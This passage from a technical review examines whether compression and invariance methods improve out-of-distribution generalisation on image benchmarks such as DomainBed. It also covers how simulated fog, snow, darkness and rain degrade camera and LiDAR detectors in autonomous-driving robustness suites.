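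Ordinary training may not keep the lights, because they don't improve the training result, and regularisation can remove such features. Zhang and Bottou trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, froze it, and trained a new linear classifier on its features for CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes. Weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%.

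They also trained four copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different random seeds and joined their features. The table compares the joined features with two alternatives of the same size. The new task was to classify iNaturalist photographs by plant or animal species.

| Network | ImageNet | New task |
|---|---|---|
| One wide network | 77.6% | 37.3% |
| Four networks trained together | 75.6% | 41.9% |
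| Four networks trained separately | 78.2% | 46.6% |

The separately trained networks were only 0.6 points better than the wide network on ImageNet but 9.3 points better on the new task. They had evidently learned different features that were nearly interchangeable in training.

These experiments used labelled data from the new task to train the new classifier, so it could learn which features were useful. A detector trained only on clear days has no labelled fog data to learn from, so its classifier may give tail lights little weight in fog even if its code retains information about them.

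Xie and Li (2024) try to retain redundant features within a bottleneck method. In Ning and colleagues' comparison, this method reached 54.2% with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, more than any other method. It used a different optimiser and learning rate from the rest, so the retained features may not explain the result. On the cement task, its R² of 0.80 was between those of the ordinary bottleneck and separation. Ning and colleagues suggest that it had kept experimental noise along with the useful features.

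### What defenders of compression can reply

The strongest evidence that compression does harm doesn't involve a bottleneck. Zhang and Bottou tested weight decay, which shrinks a network's parameters but doesn't directly limit the information in its representation. Yang and colleagues used networks with no compression penalty. But Fischer reports that networks with a conditional bottleneck were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and argues in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* that models generalise poorly partly because they retain too much information about the training data.

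Keeping more information doesn't reliably help either. Oh and colleagues compared their bottleneck with two methods that make a multimodal model encode more about the image. One trains the model to reconstruct the image, and the other trains it to predict the question. With altered images, both did slightly better than ordinary tuning on the object questions, but on the open-ended questions they scored 72.0 and 72.1, below ordinary tuning at 73.4 and the bottleneck at 74.2.

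A developer can also compress the representation used for the task and keep a richer one alongside it, as domain filtering does with its frozen copy of DINOv2. The richer representation helps detect unfamiliar inputs, but it requires running a second network and doesn't improve the task network's own predictions in fog.

The remaining disagreement is about which redundant features a shift will make unreliable. If a car's shadow and its tail lights are both redundant on clear days, training only on clear-day data gives a bottleneck no basis for keeping one over the other. Dropping the shadow protects the classifier when shadows change, but dropping the lights may hurt it in fog.

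## Do invariance methods beat ordinary training on image benchmarks?

Most invariance methods score about the same as ordinary training on the standard image benchmarks when tested under equal conditions. On datasets built around a shortcut, the differences are larger, with some methods scoring above ordinary training and others below it. A July 2026 paper on a text-based bottleneck also reports gains of several points on the standard benchmarks. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how each one chose its settings and from what the networks had learned in pre-training.

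### DomainBed and the choice of settings

By 2020, papers on domain generalisation used different networks, datasets and tuning, so their scores were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, which runs nine methods on seven datasets under the same conditions. Two datasets contain MNIST digits, coloured in one and rotated in the other. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with drawings and other styles, VLCS combines four photo collections, and Terra Incognita shows wild animals at four camera sites. For each test, they held out one environment and trained on the others. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

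The ordinary baseline was strong. On PACS it reached 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best earlier result that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list. Outside the digit datasets, the baseline was a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images. This training already makes the network less sensitive to those changes, so the comparison shows only what an invariance penalty adds to it.

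Each method got 20 random settings per test environment, and three rules for picking among them:

- Training validation picks the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments.
- Leave-one-out validation retrains without each training environment in turn and picks the settings that do best on the omitted ones.
- The oracle picks the settings that do best on images from the test environment. A developer could not do this for an unseen condition, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

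The table gives accuracy averaged over all seven datasets.

| Selection rule | Ordinary training | IRM | DANN | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 66.4% | 67.2% |
| Leave-one-out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.2% | 63.9% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.2% | 69.1% |

Under each rule, none of the eight alternatives beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

IRM's small lead in the oracle row comes entirely from coloured MNIST, where it scored 70.2% and ordinary training scored 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM was 1.8 points behind on average. With training validation, the two methods scored 51.8% and 52.0% on coloured MNIST.

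Training validation fails here because it selects models that rely on colour. When DomainBed holds out the environment with reversed colours, colour predicts the validation labels better than shape does, so the selected model uses colour and scores about 10% on the test. When DomainBed holds out either of the other two environments, the training data includes the reversed one, so colour is no longer a reliable guide and a network can get close to the 75% that shape allows. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is about 53%, close to the reported scores.

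Leave-one-out validation has another problem on this dataset, which has three environments. One is held out for testing and another for validation, so each trial network trains on a single environment, and an invariance penalty has no other environment to compare it with.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. In Ahuja and colleagues' tests on coloured MNIST, for example, a developer could tell which settings worked well for IRM only by using test images.

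The oracle's advantage also depends on whether settings can differ between test environments. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured this on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied surroundings. Choosing settings separately for each of three test environments raised average accuracy by 1.3 points over ordinary validation, compared with 0.7 points when the same settings were used for all three.

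### Changed appearance and changed correlations

Coloured MNIST is also the only DomainBed dataset in which the environment is known to change how a feature relates to the label. In the other six, the environment mainly changes how the images look. OoD-Bench (Ye et al., 2022) measures these two kinds of shift separately, as correlation shift and diversity shift. It found that methods that do well on one tend to have limitations on the other, so a single average over both can't show which method is better.

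In January 2026, Kim and colleagues compared feature-matching methods for domain adaptation, and their results show how much the kind of shift can matter. Two of the tests below measure transfer between digit datasets, using a small network and 100 unlabelled target images per class. The other two use ResNet-50 on datasets with a known shortcut. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the kind of bird. In CelebA, a set of portraits, gender correlates with hair colour, which is the label.

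| Method | House numbers to MNIST | MNIST to postal digits | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% | 63.4% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| DANN | 66.0% | 82.0% | 35.8% | 23.5% |
| CDAN | 63.4% | 80.8% | 46.2% | 24.6% |
| MK-MMD | 50.0% | 63.3% | 45.1% | 27.7% |
| CORAL | 75.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% | 31.7% |

(CDAN is a relative of DANN that also uses the predicted labels, and MK-MMD matches feature distributions without a second classifier.)

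Most of these methods help on the digits, some of them a lot. All four do worse than ordinary training on CelebA, and only CORAL does better on Waterbirds. Kim and colleagues explain that matching the overall distributions can align backgrounds or gender instead of the features that determine the label.

The design of the test probably makes the results worse. The training data contain three of the four combinations of label and shortcut, and the target contains only the rarest combination, such as waterbirds on land, so it has one class while the training data have both. Matching features across data with different label frequencies forces errors even without a shortcut, as the earlier example of cars being rarer at night showed. For Waterbirds, the methods also had only 56 unlabelled target images to match.

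Kim and colleagues' method, which guards against a range of possible label rules, reached 87.3% on Waterbirds and 85.0% on CelebA. They chose its settings using a few labelled target images, as they did for the competing methods. Without those labels, it reached 83.3% and 76.0%. But on their version of coloured MNIST, it reached only 7.5%, against 0.9% for ordinary training. A method trained on labelled target images reached 73.1%, so the images contained the necessary information.

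### When a benchmark cannot reveal a shortcut

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate under familiar conditions are also more accurate under new ones. Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that such benchmarks can't show the value of removing shortcuts. If a shortcut seriously hurt accuracy under new conditions, the models that relied on it most would do better under familiar conditions but worse under new ones, which would break the pattern.

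They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on a shortcut. A simple Gaussian example shows why a weaker shortcut isn't enough. Suppose a stable score averages +1 for cars and −1 for empty roads. A shortcut score averages ±m in training and ±m′ in the new environment, where m′ is negative if the shortcut has reversed. Both scores have a variance of 1 and vary independently within each class. The best classifier in training adds m times the shortcut to the stable score. In the new environment, it does worse than the stable score alone only if

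$$m'<\frac{\sqrt{1+m^2}-1}{m}.$$

For m = 1, removing the shortcut helps only if its strength falls below the threshold of 0.41. If the shortcut weakens from 1 to 0.5, the classifier's error rises from 8% to 14%, which looks like a shortcut failure. Removing the shortcut would raise the error further, to 16%, because only the stable score would remain. At m′ = 0, the classifier that uses the shortcut has an error of 24%, so removing it helps.

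Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading benchmarks and found that, on most of them, accuracy under new conditions still rises with accuracy under familiar ones. DomainBed's results fit this pattern. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute their strong baseline to a larger network, augmentation and careful tuning, all standard ways to improve accuracy under familiar conditions.

Results differ on Coloured MNIST. In *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, Yoshida and Naganuma (2024) compared several versions of IRM on this dataset and found that those with higher accuracy in the shifted environment had lower accuracy in the training environments. Removing a shortcut can improve performance on a benchmark like this, although its shift is artificial and extreme.

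### Errors in the encoder and errors in the classifier

WILDS, a benchmark that Koh and colleagues released in 2020, collects shifts that arise in real applications and provides separate environments for validation. In its baseline experiments, IRM and CORAL did not consistently outperform ordinary training. One of its datasets, Camelyon17, contains 450,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Three hospitals supply the training data, one the validation data and one the test data.

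To find out where such methods go wrong, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, split the error in a new environment into four parts. They measure four error rates:

1. the trained model's error in the training environments
2. the error in the new environment of the best linear classifier for that environment's codes
3. the error in the new environment of one linear classifier fitted to the codes from all environments
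4. the trained model's actual error in the new environment

Suppose these rates are 2%, 7%, 10% and 25%. The model fails to fit 2% of the training data. Another 5 points of error arise because the encoder no longer separates the classes in the new environment, and 3 more because it places them differently than in training. The last 15 points come from the classifier, since a better classifier exists for the same codes.

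Galstyan and colleagues found opposite patterns on two datasets. On a variant of coloured MNIST where each environment has its own colour for each digit, most methods made the training environments indistinguishable but not the new ones. The classes in a new environment were still separable, but the error was usually above 80% because the codes were misaligned or the classifier was wrong. One penalty on the statistical dependence between code and environment worked at the right strength, with 9% error in both training and test, but at higher strengths the codes collapsed.

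On Camelyon17, even ordinary training made features similar across hospitals. In the better models, the largest part of the error arose because the encoder no longer separated tumour from healthy tissue at the new hospital. Greater invariance was not associated with lower error, so a penalty that increased invariance had little potential to improve accuracy.

They then took a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet without labels, froze it, and trained only a linear classifier on its codes. The error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for an ordinary network trained from scratch. That network also had a different architecture, so the gain doesn't come from freezing alone. IRM on the same frozen codes had an error of 8.1%, so its penalty gave no benefit in this cleaner comparison.

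On Camelyon17, selecting a model remained difficult even with a separate validation hospital, because accuracy at that hospital was practically uncorrelated with accuracy at the test hospital.

### Pre-training as a rival explanation

If a frozen network does this well, a benchmark score may reflect pre-training more than what the method learned from the training environments. Yu and colleagues examined this by comparing linear probing of a pre-trained ResNet-50, which trains only the last layer, with fine-tuning, which trains the whole network.

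| Pre-training and test | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| With ImageNet labels, PACS photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| With ImageNet labels, PACS sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| With ImageNet labels, Office-Home average | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| Without labels (MoCo-v2), Office-Home average | 43.4% | 57.3% |

Training on the benchmark's own data adds nothing on photographs, which resemble ImageNet, but adds 31 points on sketches, which resemble it least. Yu and colleagues describe the advantage on photographs as leaked test information. They recommend pre-training without labels or training from scratch. When they re-ran ten methods under such rules, the ranking changed.

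Their results don't prove that the networks had seen the test images or near copies of them. Fine-tuning can also damage features that would have worked in the new environment, and MoCo-v2 learns from images without category labels, so its features may be harder for a linear classifier to use. Still, the comparison shows that a high score on photographs is weak evidence that a method can generalise from its training environments.

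CLIP worsens the problem because its pre-training data cover many more styles. Lyou and colleagues report that a CLIP model with no training on the benchmarks gets 96.1% on PACS, about 10 points more than DomainBed's fine-tuned ResNet-50. On Terra Incognita, it gets only 34.4%, compared with 47.2% for the ResNet-50. The two networks have different architectures, but the pattern suggests that training on captioned web images prepares a model well for artistic styles and poorly for wildlife camera images.

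Ruan and colleagues started from CLIP and trained it further with an objective of the form

$$-I(A;Z)+\lambda\,B(Z,E),$$

where A is a caption or another augmented version of the image, and B is a penalty that encourages the codes from different environments to overlap. One version of B penalises information about the environment, as DANN does, but estimates it from similarities between images instead of training an adversary. Another penalises the entropy of the code and needs no environment labels.

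They report the best results on DomainBed at the time. These results may be due mostly to CLIP, since a penalty for matching codes added less than one point in their PACS test described earlier.

Ruan and colleagues' theory treats what Yu and colleagues call leakage as a legitimate and necessary source of knowledge about the target. Both views are reasonable for different purposes. A carmaker can use whatever pre-training helps in fog, but a researcher who wants to know whether a penalty works has to compare networks with the same pre-training.

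### Invariance combined with compression

The theory of Ahuja and colleagues supports combining an invariance penalty with a bottleneck, and several groups have tried this on images. Invariant Information Bottleneck (Li and colleagues, 2022) adds a compression penalty to an IRM-like objective that also works for nonlinear classifiers. They reported an average gain of 0.9 points over 13 baselines on seven datasets. In DomainBed, a feature-matching method also beat ordinary training by 0.9 points when models were selected by leave-one-out validation, but its lead disappeared under training validation. A gain of this size can therefore easily disappear when the selection rule changes.

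Yoshida and Naganuma tested the combined method IB-IRM by asking how reliable its stated confidence is. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. If a model is calibrated in every environment, its outputs have a stable label rule. Being overconfident by the same amount everywhere would also be enough. They measure the expected calibration error, which sorts N predictions into groups B of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

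$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

Of the IRM versions compared, IB-IRM had the most consistent calibration error across environments. Versions with similar accuracy under shift could differ widely in this consistency.

Equal calibration errors do not guarantee a stable label rule, however. Suppose half of a model's predictions have 90% confidence and half have 60%. By day, 80% of the more confident predictions and 60% of the others are correct. At night, the figures are 90% and 50%. The calibration error is 5 points in both conditions, but the accuracy at each confidence level has changed. A model that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated whenever the two classes are equally common. IB-IRM penalises the variance of the output, which favours less confident predictions, and this may account for part of its consistency.

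### The text-anchored bottleneck

The strongest recent result for compression comes from Lyou and colleagues, whose method uses the text embedding of each class, described earlier, as a fixed target, or anchor. Its loss is

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+0.1\,L_{\text{align}}+L_{\text{comp}}.$$

The first term trains each image's code to be closer to its own class's anchor than to the other classes' anchors. The alignment term turns the average code of each class towards its anchor. The compression term makes that average as long as possible. If all codes have length 1, their average has length 1 when they all point in the same direction, and 0.71 when half point in one direction and half in a perpendicular one. The compression term therefore pulls the codes for photographs and sketches of the same class together without using environment labels.

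The two weights were set on PACS with ResNet-50 and kept for all datasets and networks, which limits the scope for tuning. The table gives average accuracy on VLCS, PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet, but the DINOv2 row omits DomainNet.

| Network and pre-training | Linear probing | Best earlier method | Text-anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 64.0% | 68.3% | 75.4% |
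| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 67.3% | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 75.7% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| DINOv2 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 84.9% |

These gains are far larger than the differences in DomainBed, but the plain baseline is hard to interpret. Lyou and colleagues label it linear probing and report 86.2% on PACS with ResNet-50. Yu and colleagues got 67.3% with linear probing and 85.3% with fine-tuning, so the 86.2% looks like a fine-tuning result. Lyou and colleagues list the same baseline scores for RegNetY, a different network, which suggests a copying error.

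A better control is the method's own network trained with only the classification term. With ResNet-50, this network scored 92.6% on PACS, compared with 96.9% for the full method and 85.7% for ordinary training in DomainBed. More than half of the 11-point gain over DomainBed was therefore present without the other two terms. That part may come from the anchors or from the small transformer after the image encoder. Adding the two terms raised accuracy from 73.4% to 79.0% on Office-Home and from 35.5% to 58.3% on DomainNet, though the 35.5% was below DomainBed's 41.2% for ordinary training.

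Knowledge in the text explains only part of the gain on small datasets. With random vectors as anchors, the method still reached 76.6% on Office-Home, above the best earlier method at 74.4%, so fixed targets and compression can help even when the targets have no meaning. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, random anchors gave only 36.4%, so the relations between class names seem to matter there.

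Lyou and colleagues acknowledge that leakage from pre-training obscures the true gains on these benchmarks. As a partial check, they used DINOv2, which is pre-trained without labels, and their method still beat linear probing by almost 5 points. On NICO++, where the background changes, the method reached 95.7% with ResNet-50, against 82.6% for the best competitor.

Discarding context also caused some errors. On Office-Home, the method was right on 13.4% of images that a competing method with visual guidance got wrong, and wrong on 7.1% that the competitor got right. Many of the images that only the competitor got right showed objects that are hard to identify by appearance alone, such as an oven that the method classified as a printer.

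## How much does bad weather degrade driving perception?

Bad weather can make a perception system miss almost no objects or nearly all of them, depending on the weather, its severity and the sensor. In simulations, heavy snow disables both cameras and LiDAR (which measures distances with laser pulses), while darkness disables cameras but doesn't affect LiDAR. Combining the two sensors helps in fog, rain and glare, but not in heavy snow. Most published figures come from simulated weather, and it is uncertain how well they apply to real weather.

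### Several test sets with one name

The usual way to test this comes from ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted photographs described earlier. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied it to object detectors, with 15 corruptions at five severity levels. Developers were supposed to train without these corruptions, so that the test would measure robustness to conditions absent from the training data.

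Later suites start from nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam LiDAR. Several of them share the name nuScenes-C although they contain different data:

- Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, corrupt only the camera images. Their suite, RoboBEV, has eight corruptions at three levels, including fog, snow, darkness and excessive brightness. It tests bird's-eye-view (BEV) models, which combine the camera images into a map of the scene seen from above.
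- Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, corrupt only the LiDAR scans, again with eight corruptions at three levels. The weather types are fog, snow and wet ground.
- Dong and colleagues published a suite in 2023 with 27 corruptions of camera and LiDAR data. *RoboFusion* (2024) notes that they corrupted only the validation data and left the training data clean.
- Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, use the name for tests with fog, rain, snow, sunlight and night at five levels. All of these except night affect both sensors.

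*MultiCorrupt* (2024) adds yet another set of joint camera and LiDAR corruptions to nuScenes, at least under a name of its own.

Severity levels have no common unit, so "level 3" in one suite can't be compared with "level 3" in another. Xie and colleagues darken images by a factor of 0.5, 0.4 or 0.3, and they control fog through "thickness" and "smoothness". Kong and colleagues set LiDAR snow by snowfall rate, using 0.5, 1.0 and 2.5.

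Xie and colleagues also chose their corruption levels so that performance would not be entirely destroyed. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which still uses this protocol, gives a similar reason. Limiting the levels makes models easier to compare, but such a suite can't show how often real weather leaves a detector without usable input.

### Computing mCE and mRR for one model

RoboBEV scores detectors with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which runs from 0 to 1. Half of the score is mean average precision (mAP), and the other half measures how accurately the detector estimates the position, size, orientation, speed and attributes of the objects it finds.

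Let $S_i$ be a model's NDS under corruption $i$, averaged over the three levels, and let $B_i$ be the same score for a baseline model. The corruption error and the resilience rate are

$$CE_i=\frac{1-S_i}{1-B_i},\qquad RR_i=\frac{S_i}{S_{\text{clean}}}.$$

mCE is the model's error relative to the baseline, and mRR is the share of its clean performance that it keeps, both averaged over all the corruptions. A lower mCE and a higher mRR are better.

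The table shows this calculation for BEVFormer (clean NDS 0.517), with DETR3D (clean NDS 0.422) as the baseline. Both are camera detectors.

| Corruption | DETR3D | BEVFormer | BEVFormer's CE | BEVFormer's RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.391 | 0.407 | 97.4% | 78.6% |
| Brightness | 0.400 | 0.418 | 97.0% | 80.9% |
| Darkness | 0.279 | 0.252 | 103.8% | 48.6% |
| Snow | 0.191 | 0.186 | 100.7% | 35.9% |
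| Motion blur | 0.266 | 0.270 | 99.5% | 52.1% |
| Fewer colour levels | 0.318 | 0.351 | 95.1% | 67.8% |
| Missing cameras | 0.286 | 0.315 | 95.9% | 61.0% |
| Missing frames | 0.260 | 0.302 | 94.4% | 58.3% |
| Average | 0.299 | 0.313 | **98.0%** | **60.4%** |

For fog, for example, the corruption error is (1 − 0.407)/(1 − 0.391), or 97.4%, and the resilience rate is 0.407/0.517, or 78.6%.

The two scores rank the detectors' robustness differently. BEVFormer has a lower mCE than DETR3D, whose mCE is 100% by definition, but DETR3D keeps 70.8% of its clean performance, compared with 60.4% for BEVFormer. Both results hold because BEVFormer stays ahead on corrupted images, but its lead is 0.014, down from 0.095 on clean images.

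A developer choosing between the two would usually care more about the score in bad conditions than about the share of the clean score retained. A high mRR can simply result from a low clean score. The detector with the highest mRR in RoboBEV's main comparison, 76.9%, has a clean NDS of only 0.262 and an mCE of 114%.

Both averages also mix weather with faults such as missing cameras, so the individual rows are more useful here. BEVFormer loses about a fifth of its score in fog, half in the dark and almost two thirds in snow. Two other camera networks degrade in the same order. One that outlines vehicles on the map keeps 71% of its clean score in fog, 57% in the dark and 51% in snow, and one that labels the occupied parts of the surrounding space keeps 89%, 72% and 37%.

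### Losses by weather and sensor

Zhang and colleagues' tests let researchers compare sensors under one protocol. The fog in these tests hazes the images, removes LiDAR points depending on distance and weakens the rest. Rain removes LiDAR points at random and shifts others slightly, and snow also adds false points. Sunlight adds glare to the images and noise to a small fraction of the LiDAR points.

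The table gives mAP at severity levels 3 and 5. BEVFusion combines both sensors. Grace-BEV (Zhang et al., 2026) modifies BEVFusion to cope with unreliable sensors.

| Condition | Camera (DETR3D) | LiDAR (CenterPoint) | Both (BEVFusion) | Both (Grace-BEV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| Fog | 24.5 / 17.1 | 43.1 / 34.7 | 62.0 / 50.0 | 65.2 / 55.4 |
| Rain | 24.5 / 14.9 | 46.7 / 36.7 | 57.4 / 37.4 | 61.6 / 44.0 |
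| Snow | 3.1 / 0.0 | 28.5 / 1.3 | 28.1 / 0.5 | 31.8 / 2.5 |
| Sunlight | 26.2 / 18.7 | 55.1 / 54.3 | 61.4 / 56.3 | 63.8 / 59.4 |
| Night | 12.7 / 2.0 | 56.3 / 56.3 | 62.7 / 62.1 | 64.0 / 63.6 |

In level 3 fog, the camera detector keeps 71% of its score on clean data and the LiDAR detector keeps 77%, but BEVFusion, which combines both sensors, keeps 93%. Each sensor still seems to capture enough information in fog to fill gaps in the other's data.

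BEVFusion leads the LiDAR detector by more than 10 points on clean data but falls slightly behind it in level 3 snow. At level 4, BEVFusion scores 7.0 and the LiDAR detector scores 11.9. In the heaviest rain, BEVFusion leads by only 0.7 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to corrupted features from one sensor, which degrade the shared map so that the detector can't use the information the other sensor still provides.

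RoboBEV contains a milder example of this. There, BEVFusion had an NDS of 0.693 with LiDAR alone and 0.714 with both sensors. When the camera images were dark, the score with both sensors fell to 0.679, so the detector would have done better without them. (Xie and colleagues left fog and snow out of this test because they changed only the images, and real fog and snow would disturb the LiDAR as well.)

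It is harder to tell whether very dark images still contain anything useful. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the camera detector scored 2.0 at the darkest level, while BEVFusion scored 62.1. BEVFusion's score fell to 56.2 when the camera images were blanked out. Grace-BEV, which saw blank images during training, scored 63.6 with both the darkest images and blank ones. BEVFusion's 6-point drop may therefore mostly reflect its trouble with blank images, which it never saw in training.

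### What fog and snow do to a LiDAR

Fog weakens a laser pulse twice, on its way to an object and on its way back. In the model that Kong and colleagues use, the share of the signal that returns from an object at distance $r$ is

$$e^{-2\alpha r},$$

where α measures how quickly the fog weakens the light. At α = 0.03 per metre, 22% of the signal comes back from 25 metres and 5% from 50 metres. In the earlier camera example with the same value, contrast fell to 5% only at 100 metres.

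If the echo from the fog droplets is stronger than the object's, the simulated LiDAR records a point in the fog instead of one on the object. The detector then has fewer points on real objects and extra points in empty air. Severity in this suite controls only how strongly the fog reflects. At every level, Kong and colleagues draw α, which sets how much the pulses weaken, at random from six values ranging from 0 to 0.06, so even "heavy" fog includes some scans in which the pulses don't weaken at all.

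Five LiDAR detectors tested on nuScenes kept 73–79% of their clean-data detection score (NDS) in fog, 66–71% in snow, and 95–99% on wet ground. The loss on wet ground is probably small because a wet road absorbs or deflects the pulses that hit it but doesn't affect the points on cars.

Networks that assign a class to every LiDAR point differ far more from one another. The scores below are mIoU and exclude the false points that fog and snow create.

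| Network | Clean | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFNet | 76.8 | 69.6 | 71.8 |
| MinkUNet (larger version) | 76.9 | 56.9 | 37.5 |

MinkUNet and GFNet score almost the same on clean scans. In snow, MinkUNet loses more than half its score, while GFNet loses only 5 points on the same scans. Missing information can't explain most of MinkUNet's loss, because GFNet lost so little.

Which network is more robust varies by dataset, though. In fog on SemanticKITTI, a dataset from a denser LiDAR, GFNet kept 67% of its clean score and MinkUNet kept 84%. On nuScenes, GFNet kept 91% and MinkUNet kept 74%, so a robustness ranking from one vehicle may not hold for another.

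### How much of the loss is recoverable?

Xie and colleagues retrained five camera detectors with the simulated corruptions added to the training data, then tested them on the same kinds of corruption. As explained earlier, the retrained detectors' scores are a lower bound on the performance achievable from the corrupted images. The table gives NDS before and after retraining for two of the detectors.

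| Detector | Clean | Fog | Darkness | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.422 → 0.425 | 0.391 → 0.414 | 0.279 → 0.362 | 0.191 → 0.383 |
| BEVFormer | 0.517 → 0.517 | 0.407 → 0.438 | 0.252 → 0.364 | 0.186 → 0.381 |

Retraining recovered 83% of DETR3D's loss in snow, 71% in fog and 58% in the dark. For BEVFormer, it recovered 59%, 28% and 42%.

Of these three conditions, snow was the worst for four of the five detectors before retraining, and darkness was the worst for all five afterwards. Simulated snow therefore seems to reduce performance mainly because its patterns are unfamiliar to the network, while simulated darkness may hide more of the scene. Retraining hardly changed performance on clean data for the two detectors in the table, although two of the others lost 2 to 3 points on the 100-point scale.

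The remaining loss doesn't necessarily mean that fog erased information the models need. After retraining, DETR3D's fog score is only 2% below its original clean score, but BEVFormer's is 15% below on the same images. BEVFormer may rely on finer detail that the fog erases, or it may need more training on fog, and these scores don't show which.

Differences between networks also suggest that some of the loss is avoidable. Xie and colleagues compared versions of the detector SRCN3D with different image encoders. In snow, the version with VoVNet kept 59% of its clean score, and the one with ResNet kept 45%. With motion blur, the ResNet version did better, keeping 61% compared with 51% for VoVNet.

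They then measured how much corrupting the images changed each encoder's features. To do this, they compared Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features occur together and so resemble the covariances that CORAL matches.

| Encoder | Feature change in snow | Feature change with motion blur |
|---|---|---|
| VoVNet | 4.17 | 5.43 |
| ResNet | 11.47 | 2.10 |

In each case, the encoder whose features changed less also lost less accuracy. This fits the idea behind invariance methods, but it is a correlation across two encoders and two corruptions, and neither encoder was trained to be invariant. It doesn't show whether forcing the features to change less would also reduce the loss of accuracy.

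Depth estimation is another weak point. Some camera detectors place objects on the map by estimating a distance for every pixel, so a wrong estimate puts a correctly recognised car in the wrong place. Xie and colleagues found that snow and darkness disturbed these estimates most and caused the largest drops in detection. BEVDet, which estimates depth in this way, kept 17% of its clean NDS in snow, compared with 45% for DETR3D, which doesn't. BEVDet also received smaller images and lacked DETR3D's pre-training, so the gap can't be attributed to depth estimation alone.

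Retraining on the test corruptions helps show what information the images still contain, but the result no longer measures robustness to unfamiliar weather. Xie and colleagues warn against reporting it as if it did, but some evaluations still don't separate the two. In *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) pre-train an image encoder on all the corruption types in the suite by Dong and colleagues, then evaluate their detector on that suite. In one test with fog and snow, it reached an average precision of 86.7% for cars, against 62.6% for a competing detector. Some of that 24-point lead may come from pre-training on the test corruptions.

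### Does simulated weather predict real weather?

Since nuScenes includes some drives at night and in rain, Xie and colleagues could test a camera detector, FCOS3D, on real conditions absent from its training data. They trained one version normally and another with the simulated corruptions added. The table gives mAP on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training data | Test data | Ordinary training | With simulated corruptions |
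|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Day | 30.5 | 30.7 |
| Day | Night | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Dry | Dry | 29.7 | 29.9 |
| Dry | Rain | 21.5 | 22.7 |

A detector trained by day was almost useless at night. Rain was much less harmful, and the detector kept 72% of its score.

Training on simulated corruptions raised the night-time NDS by 45.8%, from 0.085 to 0.125, and Xie and colleagues conclude from this that their simulation is realistic. But the gain closed only 13% of the gap to the daytime score of 0.387. On simulated darkness, the same kind of training had closed 42% of BEVFormer's gap and 58% of DETR3D's. These are different detectors, but the difference suggests that the simulation leaves out a lot of what lowers scores on real night drives. Some of that may not be darkness, since the night drives also differ in their streets and traffic.

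The night result doesn't carry over to every detector either. In the real street images from the start of this report, the newer detector built on DINOv2 kept 83% of its clear-day score on clear nights and 77% in daytime fog, while the older Faster R-CNN kept 67% and 58%. Those detectors only had to draw boxes in the image, whereas FCOS3D also had to estimate each object's distance from a single image, which is probably harder at night. DINOv2's extensive pre-training may well have included dark images.

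As another check, Xie and colleagues compared the pixel histograms of simulated and real weather images, which count how many pixels have each brightness. They used datasets such as ACDC, which contains street scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night, with matching clear images from the same places and the same types of sensor. The simulated and real histograms followed similar trends.

Their own results show why this is weak evidence. Motion blur barely changed the histogram but caused a large loss of accuracy, while fog and brightness changed it more and caused the smallest losses. Image sets with similar histograms can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

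RoboBEV's simulated fog is probably easier for detectors than real fog. DETR3D keeps 93% of its clean NDS in the simulated fog, far more than either detector kept of its mAP in real fog. The scores aren't directly comparable, because a detector can miss many objects and still earn NDS credit for describing the others accurately. But the simulator's two fog settings, thickness and smoothness, don't account for the distance to each object, so it probably leaves distant cars too visible.

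Results also differ between simulators. DETR3D kept 45% of its NDS in RoboBEV's simulated snow, averaged over three severity levels. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated snow, it kept 33% of its mAP at level 1 and 9% at level 3. The different metrics explain only part of this gap. A figure for the loss in snow is therefore hard to interpret without the simulator and severity level.

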